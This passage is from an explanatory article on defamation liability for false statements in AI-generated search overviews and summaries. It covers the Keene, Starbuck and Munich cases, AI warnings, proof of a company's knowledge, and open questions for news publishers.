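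A federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's claim proceed in September 2026 and treated whether a warning had appeared at all as a disputed fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Companies that depend on such warnings therefore need a record of what each reader saw. A warning in the terms and conditions or behind an icon would be much harder to rely on.

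The Munich court rejected Google's similar defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. As Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, the judges found that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave the reader no sign that it might be unreliable. Google had labelled the text "Overview with AI" and linked individual passages to sources. Like Rivers, the judges did not make the reader responsible for checking. Because they found no sign of unreliability, their ruling doesn't show what would happen if each claim had a clear warning beside it.

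There is a good argument for giving such warnings some weight, because a reader who sees "AI may make mistakes" beside an accusation has a reason to check it before repeating it, and a company that warns people behaves better than one that doesn't. The argument is weaker against the person accused, who never agreed to the warning and still loses customers if readers ignore it. Wolf River's customer walked away even after hearing directly that the claim was false. A general warning also applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help readers find the false one.

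#### Knowing about the mistake

In US law, a public figure has to prove that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It is hard to show that anyone at Google knew about a sentence its software had just written, so earlier complaints matter. Starbuck says Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. Keene says that he complained in May 2025 and that Google apologised privately, yet false overviews about him continued into September 2026.

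In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers sent their complaint to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Grünecker thinks the most important part of the ruling may be the court's suggestion that a provider should check a disputed summary against its sources once somebody complains, even if the mistake isn't obvious. A label with a working address for complaints would therefore help readers and also make it easier to prove when the company learned of the mistake.

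### What remains undecided for a news page

None of these cases involved a newspaper whose supplier's AI had written part of its page. The closest rulings leave these questions open:

| Wrong text on or about the pool page | Closest ruling | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's chatbot misstates its subscription terms | Moffatt | Whether a clear warning beside the answer would protect the newspaper |
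| The newspaper's AI summary accuses a builder of fraud | Munich | Whether a court would treat a publisher as strictly as a search engine |
| A supplier's chatbot makes the same accusation on the newspaper's site | Moffatt and Munich, in part | Whether the builder could win against the newspaper, the supplier or both |
| The browser's summary makes the same accusation | Munich | Whether it matters that only one reader requested and saw it |
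| A phone summary puts a false headline under the newspaper's name | None | Whether the newspaper could sue over words it never published |

The EU AI Act's labelling rules are unlikely to settle these questions. The Munich judges noted that the Act lets people complain to a public authority in addition to their existing legal claims. The builder could therefore still sue a newspaper that followed the labelling rules or qualified for the editorial exemption.

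Keene's complaint includes an example of the last problem in the table. According to the complaint, the overview attributed the claim about a life sentence to Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Keene is suing over damage to his own reputation, and Wikipedia is not part of the case.
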